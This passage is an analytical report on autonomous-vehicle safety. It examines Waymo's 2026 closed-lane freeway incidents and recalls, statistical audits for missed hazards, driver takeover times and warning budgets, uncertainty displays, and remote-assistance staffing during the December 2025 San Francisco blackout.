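In its recall report the following month, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is a sensible response to a minor side impact, but here it harmed the woman further. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that her feet and lower legs had remained visible to one of the car's side cameras.

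Cruise did not publish a confidence value for the side-impact label, so we can't tell whether the software was certain or had no rule for handling doubt at that point. As Koopman noted, the car did not wait for remote help before moving. A fixed rule would have worked better here than an uncertainty trigger. The rule would keep the car still after any collision that might involve a person until a human has looked. The car had already stopped, so waiting would only have caused a delay.

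### Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in spring, received a software fix, and did so again in autumn. Waymo reported the spring incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane.

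Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the dates of the two autumn incidents that California's DMV singled out. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

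On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The restriction covers both its commercial service and its driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas.

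Rivers reports that in the recall that followed on November 19, Waymo listed eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. If the DMV's and Waymo's dates are both right, the Route 101 cars belong to the earlier group and the November 9 incidents were separate. That would matter because Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to reduce exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a full remedy in late November.

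### Whether the cars sensed a problem or asked for help

The public accounts of these incidents give a partial answer on what the cars recognised and none on whether they requested help.

| Incident | What the car recognised | Whether it asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, April 11 and 19 | It did not recognise the closure signs | Not stated |
| Bay Area, May 18 | It failed to recognise the work zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both | Not stated |
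| Route 101, November 5 | Not stated for these cars | Not stated |
| Traffic break, November 6 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Closed lanes, November 9 | Waymo's general description is that cars improperly recognised closed lanes | Not stated |

The Phoenix incidents are the closest to clear cases of missed hazards. Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, so they would have had no recognised sign to attach an uncertainty score to. A car could still have become uncertain about something else, such as an unexpected row of cones.

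Waymo's "and/or" leaves two explanations open for the Bay Area incidents. If a car failed to recognise the work zone, better detection might have produced a call. If it recognised the zone but gave another hazard priority, the error was in its priorities, and it may not have been uncertain at all. A recall earlier in the year shows that detection alone is not enough. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on faster roads slowed but might not stop.

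At least one passenger noticed a change before the car entered the work zone. Elliot Slade, who was riding in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" near the point where the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). That might mean the car kept revising its planned path, as BMW's test cars often did before a disengagement. But a passenger cannot see the car's uncertainty score, and a car can move jerkily even when that score is low.

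With Waymo's spring software remedy, the car slows down when it detects that it "may be" in a construction zone, so it now responds without being certain. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that enter a freeway work zone. This suggests that assistants could previously do less for such cars, but it doesn't show whether the cars had called them. Waymo left blank the recall form's field for any warning that can occur, but this is weak evidence either way because the field covers warnings of a defect in general rather than calls to remote staff.

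The other recall that Waymo filed on November 19 followed, according to Claims Journal, a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A car can detect that it has lost sight of the officer without estimating its confidence. A rule could then make it hold its position or ask for help until it sees the officer again.

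### Waymo's reply and its crash record

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the company told ABC News the episodes flagged by the DMV caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo also points to its record across the miles it has driven without anyone at the wheel, for which it reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury.

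Those figures are compatible with the DMV's finding that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". A crash rate averages over all driving, most of which is nowhere near a work zone. It also counts only misses that end in a collision, so it excludes a car that drives through a closed lane while the workers are elsewhere. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still regularly miss one type of hazard.

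The word "isolated" is harder to defend, because seven cars made the same kind of error in one region on one day, a month after five had done so in Phoenix. Cars that run the same software tend to fail in the same way in the same situation, so one kind of hazard that the software misses can cause many incidents before anyone fixes the problem.

### How to look for misses

A developer should begin with records that do not depend on the car's perception. Police officers, road crews, passengers and other drivers notice errors that the software misses, and roadside cameras can confirm them. For planned closures, road agencies' records of which lanes they closed and when are an even better source. A developer can compare these schedules with the fleet's recorded positions and list every car that drove in a closed lane. This method would work even if no car detected the cones, but it depends on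 accurate schedules and misses emergency closures.

The next step is to search the logs for near misses. Useful signs include hard braking, sudden swerves, takeovers by safety drivers, warnings that a filter suppressed, and labels or planned paths that kept changing. The developer should also investigate minor events. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car hit a post in a bicycle lane, and one safety driver had to take control to avoid a head-on collision.

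Near-miss searches can also overlook hazards, because a car that drives through an empty work zone with high confidence may not brake, swerve or change its plan.

Developers can find some of these unflagged errors by running newer software on stored sensor data and reviewing each place where it detects a hazard that the old software ignored. Offline software can also use later frames, so it can correctly label an object that was ambiguous at 60 metres but clear at 10. After the Tempe crash, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported.

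That result is encouraging but not an independent test, because Uber's engineers already knew about the crash when they revised the software. Replaying recordings that nobody has singled out is more informative. Even then, the old and new models may share training data, and replay will not reveal a hazard that both of them miss.

For this reason, the developer also needs people to review randomly chosen stretches of driving in which nothing seemed to happen. Reviewers should watch the raw video before they see the software's labels, since a high-confidence label could lead them to mistake a closed lane for an open one. They will still miss some hazards. The developer can measure how many by mixing in recordings with known hazards and counting the ones reviewers miss.

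### How many quiet segments to check

Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen segments and find no missed hazards. If the true miss rate is *p* and the segments are independent, the probability of that result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. A higher miss rate would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time. Solving for *p* gives

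*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The next table shows what it requires, assuming that a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each segment.

| To show that misses are rarer than | Segments to check, with no misses found | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 hours |
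| 1 in 198,000 | 594,000 | 4,950 hours |

The last row uses the miss rate from the earlier example of a million road segments. Confirming a rate that low would take one person about two and a half working years, and finding a single miss would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If reviewers notice only 80% of missed hazards, the bound for a sample with no misses found rises to 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*.

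The formula also assumes that misses occur independently, but Waymo's did not. Its 13 spring incidents fell on three dates. A sample of 3,000 segments from a few quiet nights could easily contain no closures and give a falsely reassuring bound. The developer should spread the sample over many places and dates and start a new count after each major software update.

Sampling where misses are likely is much more efficient. In the same example, suppose closure schedules show that 10,000 of the roughly 990,000 segments without a call lie near road works. If a random sample of 3,000 from the whole set contains no misses, there could still be up to 990 in the set. If a random sample of 3,000 from the segments near road works contains none, there could still be up to about 10 among those segments, but this result doesn't limit the number of misses in the remaining 980,000. A sensible audit would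 therefore check the risky places heavily and everything else lightly, and report the two bounds separately.

The same arithmetic applies to a claimed fix. According to ABC News, the DMV wants sufficient evidence that Waymo's cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones before they return to California's freeways. If the cars encounter 300 separate closures and enter none, the true failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a fleet that encountered 100 closures a night would average one entry a night. The DMV would therefore need a much larger test, or a human check on every closure in the meantime.

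## Allowing enough time for a driver to take over

An automated car's call to its driver helps only if the driver has enough time to respond. Across 129 studies, drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to act on the controls. The average doesn't show the slow responses, which matter most for safety, and a driver may turn the wheel before understanding the situation. In tests, some signals gave one to three seconds of warning, which at motorway speed is too short for a driver who is reading a phone. Even seven seconds is too short for the slowest drivers, so the car has to be able to slow down and stop without them.

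### From the request to stable driving

A driver who is reading a phone when the takeover request sounds has to notice the request, look up, work out what is happening, decide what to do, and put the phone down before taking the wheel. Researchers time some of these steps separately, although the steps overlap in practice.

| Step | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Noticing the request | Time until the driver's gaze starts to move |
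| Looking up | Time until the eyes are on the road |
| Understanding and deciding | No direct measure, though a mirror check is a partial sign |
| Hands and feet on the controls | Time until the hands are on the wheel |
| First deliberate input | Takeover time, which often ends when the wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% |
| Stable driving | How well the driver then holds the lane, speed and distance |

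Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, so it leaves out the last step, stabilising the vehicle, which can be the longest. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which drivers took 40 seconds to do this.

Touching the controls quickly is little evidence that a driver has understood the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet ready barely changed between situations, so the movement may be largely a reflex. A fast response can be a bad sign, because drivers respond fastest when they have little time left, and in several experiments these hurried drivers braked or steered too sharply.

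Drivers can also do the wrong thing without realising it. In the experiment described in *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, more than three-quarters of drivers accelerated and steered instead of braking after the automation disengaged. A third of those drivers later believed they had braked. All participants received a sound and a visual warning, but half reported not seeing the visual one.

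Some researchers therefore try to predict how well a driver will steer and brake in the first seconds after a handover. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, note that eyes on the road and hands on the wheel are only weakly related to a safe takeover. Their model uses the driver's latest inputs to estimate how accurately the driver judges distances, how strongly they react to approaching objects, and how delayed their actions are. In a test with 41 people, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers than models that did not adapt to the driver, and it predicted them earlier. A car with such a model could keep correcting dangerous inputs after the driver has taken the wheel.

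### How long drivers take

The largest collection of takeover times comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and extracted 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down for 60 seconds, so drivers had no reason to hurry.

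Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of a single change.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around the car* | +0.49 s |
| A visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
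| A request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A request with sound instead of a visual signal only* | −1.41 s |

(Rows with an asterisk rest on five or fewer studies.)

The first row shows that drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, averaging 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. With time to spare, people check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. A developer who halves the time budget will therefore record faster takeovers, but this doesn't mean the drivers needed less time.

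The effect of handheld devices is more useful for design. Moving the arms from another task to the controls takes longer than perceiving and processing the request. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that drivers not use handheld devices when urgent takeovers are possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option. They found no consistent effect of age.

The overall average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for a private owner's first real takeover. People take over about a second faster the second time, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions. The averages also omit the worst outcomes, because drivers who never responded had no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues warn that collision risk depends on the slowest responses and that their averages cannot show which time budget is safe. They found that takeover times varied more in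 groups with a higher average (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers by more.

### Why test drivers respond faster

California's early disengagement reports contain much shorter times. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), the state at first required companies to report how long the driver took to resume control. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the times for 652 system failures in Google and Mercedes-Benz test cars. The average was 0.83 seconds for Google and 0.84 for Mercedes-Benz. Other companies gave only upper limits, such as "less than one second".

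These times come from people whose job was to watch the car. Google's test drivers were formally trained, stayed constantly alert, and had instructions to take control as often as they felt necessary. They may already have seen the problem developing when the alert came. Someone reading a phone first learns of the problem from the alert, and only then can look up, understand the situation and reach for the controls. A designer who allows 0.83 seconds for a Level 3 takeover would be planning for an unusually good Level 2 driver.

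Even trained drivers were sometimes slow. The Mercedes-Benz times averaged 0.84 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds. Since no response can take less than zero seconds, a spread that wide means some responses took much longer than the average. Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times rose as the cars covered more miles, which they attribute to growing trust. If they are right, an owner who has driven for a year without a request to take over may respond more slowly than in the first week.

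The average was also longer at some companies. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and others of 1,143 takeovers, in which four manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

### Test tracks and public roads

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower to respond. Zhang and colleagues expect the direction of the effects to carry over to real roads, but not necessarily the number of seconds.

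Experiments in traffic use a hidden human driver to imitate an automated car. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2021) tested thirty drivers this way on public roads. Each received four takeover requests and had to press two buttons on the steering wheel to switch off the automation. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, reports that all thirty of its participants switched it off within ten seconds. The order and timing of their actions varied, and their response was more closely associated with where they were looking when the request came than with how many requests they had already received.

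Thirty people are too few to establish that ten seconds is enough for everyone. Even if none of the thirty needs longer, the true share of drivers who do could still be as high as 9.5%, by the same calculation used for missed hazards. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and they had to press two buttons rather than handle a hazard.

*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) found that drivers on real roads handled conflicts more safely when the request came earlier. Drivers may also need extra time because of the automation itself. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues) summarises simulator studies in which people drove worse, responded later and swerved more aggressively after a period of automated driving. Longer periods seemed to make this worse.

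### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Drivers who have enough time and are paying attention can still crash if they expect the car to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports test-track experiments with a car that appeared to steer and brake by itself. The drivers had to supervise it, as at Level 2. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

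Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) report in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* that the object was briefly visible to these drivers about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead vehicle, and came back into view about 3 seconds (60 metres) ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might not handle objects in the lane, yet almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected it to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. Some never put their hands on the wheel, but requiring drivers to keep their hands on it made no difference to how they responded.

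A takeover request would probably have prevented some of these crashes, because the driver would have known that the car was not going to deal with the problem. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a supervising driver to catch hazards that the system misses than against takeover requests. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about steering failures without a warning. Drivers' responses depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally occupied they were, and the model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible situations.

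### Choosing a time budget

The time budget is how long a driver has to act after a takeover request. Many experiments measure it as the time from the request until the car would reach the obstacle. This overstates the time available, because the driver must act before then to avoid a crash.

Liang and colleagues propose splitting the budget into two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

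The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre after the first input and allows for errors in the prediction. In the tabulated experiments, researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, and the 6-second buffer brought the total to nearly 9 seconds. One study found that drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate.

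These recommendations are probably on the low side. In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Several experiments tested only two budgets, such as 4 and 7 seconds, so they could not have shown that drivers needed 12. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, but the review cites evidence that drivers still understand the situation poorly after seven seconds and that this budget may be too short for most drivers on real roads.

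A budget can also be too long. If the request comes long before any visible reason for it, the driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes first improve as the budget grows and then slowly decline, which experiments would need to test. Preferences also vary, and older participants in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

An adaptive budget would avoid both problems if the car could predict how long its driver needs. An earlier Delft experiment shows how hard that prediction is. In *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) tested 57 drivers in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway. The drivers worked on a memory task until the car was seven seconds away from two crashed vehicles and asked them to take over. Each driver did this nine times,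 with varying traffic and task difficulty.

The researchers analysed 479 takeovers. Thirteen facts about the driver, including age, experience and trust in automation, explained only about 1% of the variation in takeover time. The drivers' own ratings of their spare mental capacity explained 13%, and both together explained 14%. The predictions were off by 0.94 seconds on average. A car has to give enough time to one particular driver, so this weak individual prediction is the relevant result. The correlation between spare capacity and takeover time was almost perfect (−0.98) only after the researchers averaged the takeovers at each level of capacity. A real car also could not use these ratings to predict takeover time, because the drivers gave them after each takeover.

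The analysis left out 16 takeovers in which the driver either acted before the request or forgot to press the button that activated manual control. Leaving them out makes sense when measuring response times, but on a road, a driver who forgets the button cannot steer the car.

Predicting broad categories is easier. Using simulator data from the ten seconds before each request, DeepTake predicted whether the driver would respond with 96% accuracy, which of three ranges the takeover time would fall into with 93% accuracy, and the quality of the takeover with 83% accuracy. Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest a use that doesn't require an exact time. If the predicted takeover time is longer than the car's detection range allows, the car can tell the driver to put the other task aside before any request is necessary.

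### Distances at 110 km/h

At 110 km/h, a car travels 30.6 metres every second, or about 214 metres in seven seconds and 306 metres in ten. It covers 83 metres in the 2.72 seconds of an average takeover, compared with 25 metres in the 0.83 seconds a test driver takes.

The driver then needs room to stop. Braking hard, at 5 metres per second squared, takes 93 metres from this speed. If the obstacle is stationary and the driver cannot steer around it, the latest moment to start braking is

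*t* = *T* − *v* / (2*a*)

where *T* is the time from the request to the obstacle at constant speed, *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. The last term is 3.1 seconds here, so a driver with a seven-second warning must brake within 3.9 seconds.

To estimate how many drivers would be too slow, we need the spread of individual times as well as the average. Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Li and others (2018) in which drivers were reading before the request. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79, and older drivers took 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. For the next table, we assume that individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail of slow responses usually seen in such experiments.

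| Time from request to obstacle | Distance | Latest moment to brake | Younger readers who are too slow | Older readers who are too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 92 m | Already too late | All | All |
| 7 s | 214 m | 3.9 s | 34% | 51% |
| 10 s | 306 m | 6.9 s | 5% | 9% |
| 15 s | 458 m | 11.9 s | 0.3% | 0.4% |

These percentages are rough. The drivers in that experiment were not in an urgent situation, and most would have hurried if they had seen an obstacle. Some could also avoid the obstacle by braking harder or steering around it. But the distribution does not include anyone who is asleep or never hears the request. Even with these corrections, the average driver who had been reading could stop after a seven-second warning only if everything else went well, and the slowest drivers would need at least twice as much warning.

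### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, now at speeds of up to 130 km/h. After a takeover request, the car keeps driving, and the request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must start a manoeuvre that brings it to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, but it may start at once after a severe failure.

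Under the regulation, deceleration during the manoeuvre should not exceed 4 metres per second squared. A car that waits ten seconds at 110 km/h and then brakes at that rate needs another 117 metres and nearly eight seconds to stop. In total, it travels 422 metres in the roughly 18 seconds after the request.

The system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before it reaches an event the system can plan for, such as the end of the permitted motorway section. For an unplanned event, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. A rise in uncertainty will usually be unplanned, so the driver may have less than ten seconds before the car reaches the hazard. If a collision becomes imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

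The car can also give the driver more time by slowing down as soon as it issues the request. Suppose it is travelling at 110 km/h and is 214 metres from an obstacle, which it would reach in seven seconds at that speed. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches the obstacle after 10.9 seconds, at 32 km/h. If the driver still hasn't responded when the car is halfway to the obstacle, slightly firmer braking is enough to stop it in time. A developer can reasonably let the car start braking gently at a lower level of uncertainty than the level that triggers a takeover request.

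### Which handovers leave enough time

The next table compares the warning times in earlier tests with the time needed by a driver who is reading. The distances assume 110 km/h, although some tests took place at lower speeds.

| Reason for the handover | Warning | Distance | Can a driver who is reading take over in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known exit or the mapped end of the operating area | A minute or more | 1.8 km or more | Yes, and the car can stop if there is no response |
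| A fault in a part that has a backup | As long as the backup keeps working | Varies | Yes, if the backup lasts at least 15 seconds and can also stop the car |
| A disengagement predicted from earlier failures | 7 s | 214 m | Often, but the car must slow down at once and be able to stop |
| Disagreement among neural networks in a simulator | 1–3 s | 31–92 m | No |
| Closing speed and distance in Level 2 cars | About 1 s | 31–38 m | No |
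| A missed hazard | None | None | No |

The seven-second row refers to Kuhn's combined model for the BMW test cars. The seven seconds ended at the disengagement, not at a collision, so some drivers would have had a little longer.

An uncertainty trigger can therefore hand a moving car to a distracted driver only when the signal rises at least ten to fifteen seconds before the hazard. None of these tests produced a signal that early. When the warning is shorter, the trigger should make the car slow down or stop before the driver takes over. Calling a remote assistant would not solve the problem at these speeds, because network delay and any wait for a free assistant would use up some of the few seconds available.

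By contrast, a Level 2 driver who is watching the road and has both hands free can respond to a warning of two or three seconds, as the California times suggest, provided the warning makes clear that the car will not act.

### Showing the driver how uncertain the system is

A car can display its uncertainty all the time, or alert the driver before it reaches the threshold, so that the driver has already looked up when the request comes. Drivers respond about half a second faster to requests they can anticipate, so this approach is plausible, and several experiments have tested it directly.

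In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car driving in snow. Drivers who saw a continuous display of how well the car could handle the conditions took control faster when needed, on average, than drivers without the display. They also spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the system less.

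Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed some drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a longer time to collision than drivers without the symbol. They also understood the situation better and trusted the automation more. The two experiments had different results for trust, perhaps because drivers experience a constant display of uncertainty differently from a symbol that appears only when the automation is uncertain.

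An uncertainty display can itself burden drivers, and having to keep checking it takes away much of the benefit of a Level 3 car. In *Automation transparency* (2019), Alexander Kunze and colleagues showed drivers a stylised heartbeat and a number that changed with the system's uncertainty. Takeovers were safer, and drivers looked at the road more when uncertainty was high. But their workload rose significantly, and the display interfered with the visual task they were doing.

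An occasional alert requires less of the driver. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested a preparatory alert before the takeover request in an online simulation with 60 participants. With the alert, participants rated their preparedness and the amount of notice higher, and better understood the reason for the request. Switching away from a very distracting task became only modestly easier. Ratings from people at a computer do not establish that they would have driven more safely, so the alert still needs to be tested in a moving car.

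Both designs depend on the uncertainty rising before the car reaches the hazard. The drivers in Helldin and colleagues' experiment looked away from the road more when they had the display, which was reasonable because the display reflected the car's real difficulty in the snow. But if the software confidently mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the same display would show low uncertainty, and a driver relying on it would have even less reason to look up.

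## Staffing remote assistance and checking its answers

A driverless taxi that calls for help needs an available assistant and a correct answer. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's assistants could not keep up with the requests, and stopped cars blocked traffic and an ambulance. Three weeks later in Austin, an assistant gave a wrong answer, and a Waymo car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. The companies have not said how often their cars request help or how often their assistants are wrong, so outsiders have to assume figures to calculate how missed hazards and wrong answers combine.

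### A request, step by step

On February 3, 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies a list of questions about their remote assistance. The replies from Aurora (2026) and the other six (May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) describe the process in varying detail. At Waymo, it works like this:

1. The car encounters an ambiguous situation and sends a question.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free assistant who holds a certificate for that type of request.
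3. The car stays in control of its own driving, and the software keeps trying to resolve the question. In the "vast majority" of cases it succeeds before the assistant answers.
4. Otherwise, the assistant looks at the scene and answers. The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".
5. The software uses or rejects the answer, and the assistant returns to the pool.

Waymo's cars may send a question even when the software "can confidently proceed", so uncertainty does not trigger every request. If the software usually resolves the question before a person answers and then drives safely, most requests are false alarms, as many of Cruise's seem to have been.

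Remote assistants answer questions that range from whether the car is clean to which path it should take around an obstacle. At Motional, the car stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% in 2026. As the software learns to handle common cases, the mix of questions changes, so an error rate measured on last year's requests may not apply to this year's.

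Tesla also allows remote driving at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 miles per hour onto the shoulder of a fast road, but said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

### What the Senate inquiry found

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, written by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey rather than a committee, summarises the replies and argues for federal standards. Its first finding is that all seven companies refused to say how often their assistants intervene.

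Waymo replied that the raw number of requests was not material to understanding how well its software performs, and treated the detailed figures as trade secrets. May Mobility wrote that such figures were not comparable between companies and could mislead. Both companies have a point, because a cautious car will request help more often than a reckless one. But without the request rate, nobody outside a company can check whether it has enough assistants.

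The companies were more open about network delay, the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

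(A dash means that Markey's office gives no figure. Waymo's figures are medians.)

Markey's office considers the spread a safety risk and cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, where the car keeps driving itself. At 35 miles per hour, a car covers about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds but 78 metres in five seconds. The time an assistant takes to look and answer therefore matters far more than the network delay, and both are too long for collision avoidance. Waymo says its requests are not designed for that purpose.

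All seven companies also said that the car remains responsible for driving safely and can reject bad advice from an assistant. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Markey's office doubts these assurances because of what happened in Austin.

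### What 70 assistants can handle

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines.

Suppose that each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time. This is an assumption, because Waymo does not publish the handling time. One assistant could then handle 120 requests an hour, and the whole team could handle

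70 × 120 = 8,400 requests an hour, or 8,400 / 3,000 = 2.8 per car.

The ratio of 70 assistants to 3,000 cars doesn't show that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. A commentary on Human Progress treats it as evidence of this, and the claim may be true, but the team could keep up with frequent requests. It could answer 2.8 requests per car per hour, or one from each car about every 21 minutes. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour, so the team could answer one request every 2.8 miles. Cruise's cars requested help less often than that in 2023, when they needed a session every four to five miles.

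8,400 is also a maximum, because it assumes all 70 assistants work without a pause. Some are on a team that handles collisions and the police, which takes much longer than 30 seconds, and others may lack the certificate for a particular question. The next table shows how quickly capacity falls.

| Assistants free for this type of request | 30 seconds each | 2 minutes each | 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
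| 70 | 8,400 an hour | 2,100 an hour | 840 an hour |
| 35 | 4,200 an hour | 1,050 an hour | 420 an hour |
| 10 | 1,200 an hour | 300 an hour | 120 an hour |

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing and wait for the answer.

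Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with its fire, police and emergency departments. The two filings together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Waymo's cars begin to encounter dark signals, without notable problems in crossing them, according to Waymo. |
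| 2:20 PM | Firefighters arriving at the failed substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 5:00 PM | Confirmation requests rise well above their normal level, and answers take longer. |
| 5:14 PM | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car then blocks. |
| 5:28 PM | City staff call Waymo's hotline for first responders about the ambulance. |
| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers call about another Waymo car, which is blocking a fire crew. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher is still on hold. |
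| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 6:00–8:00 PM | The city receives more reports of stopped driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in that area. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the other stops, of which there were at most 64.

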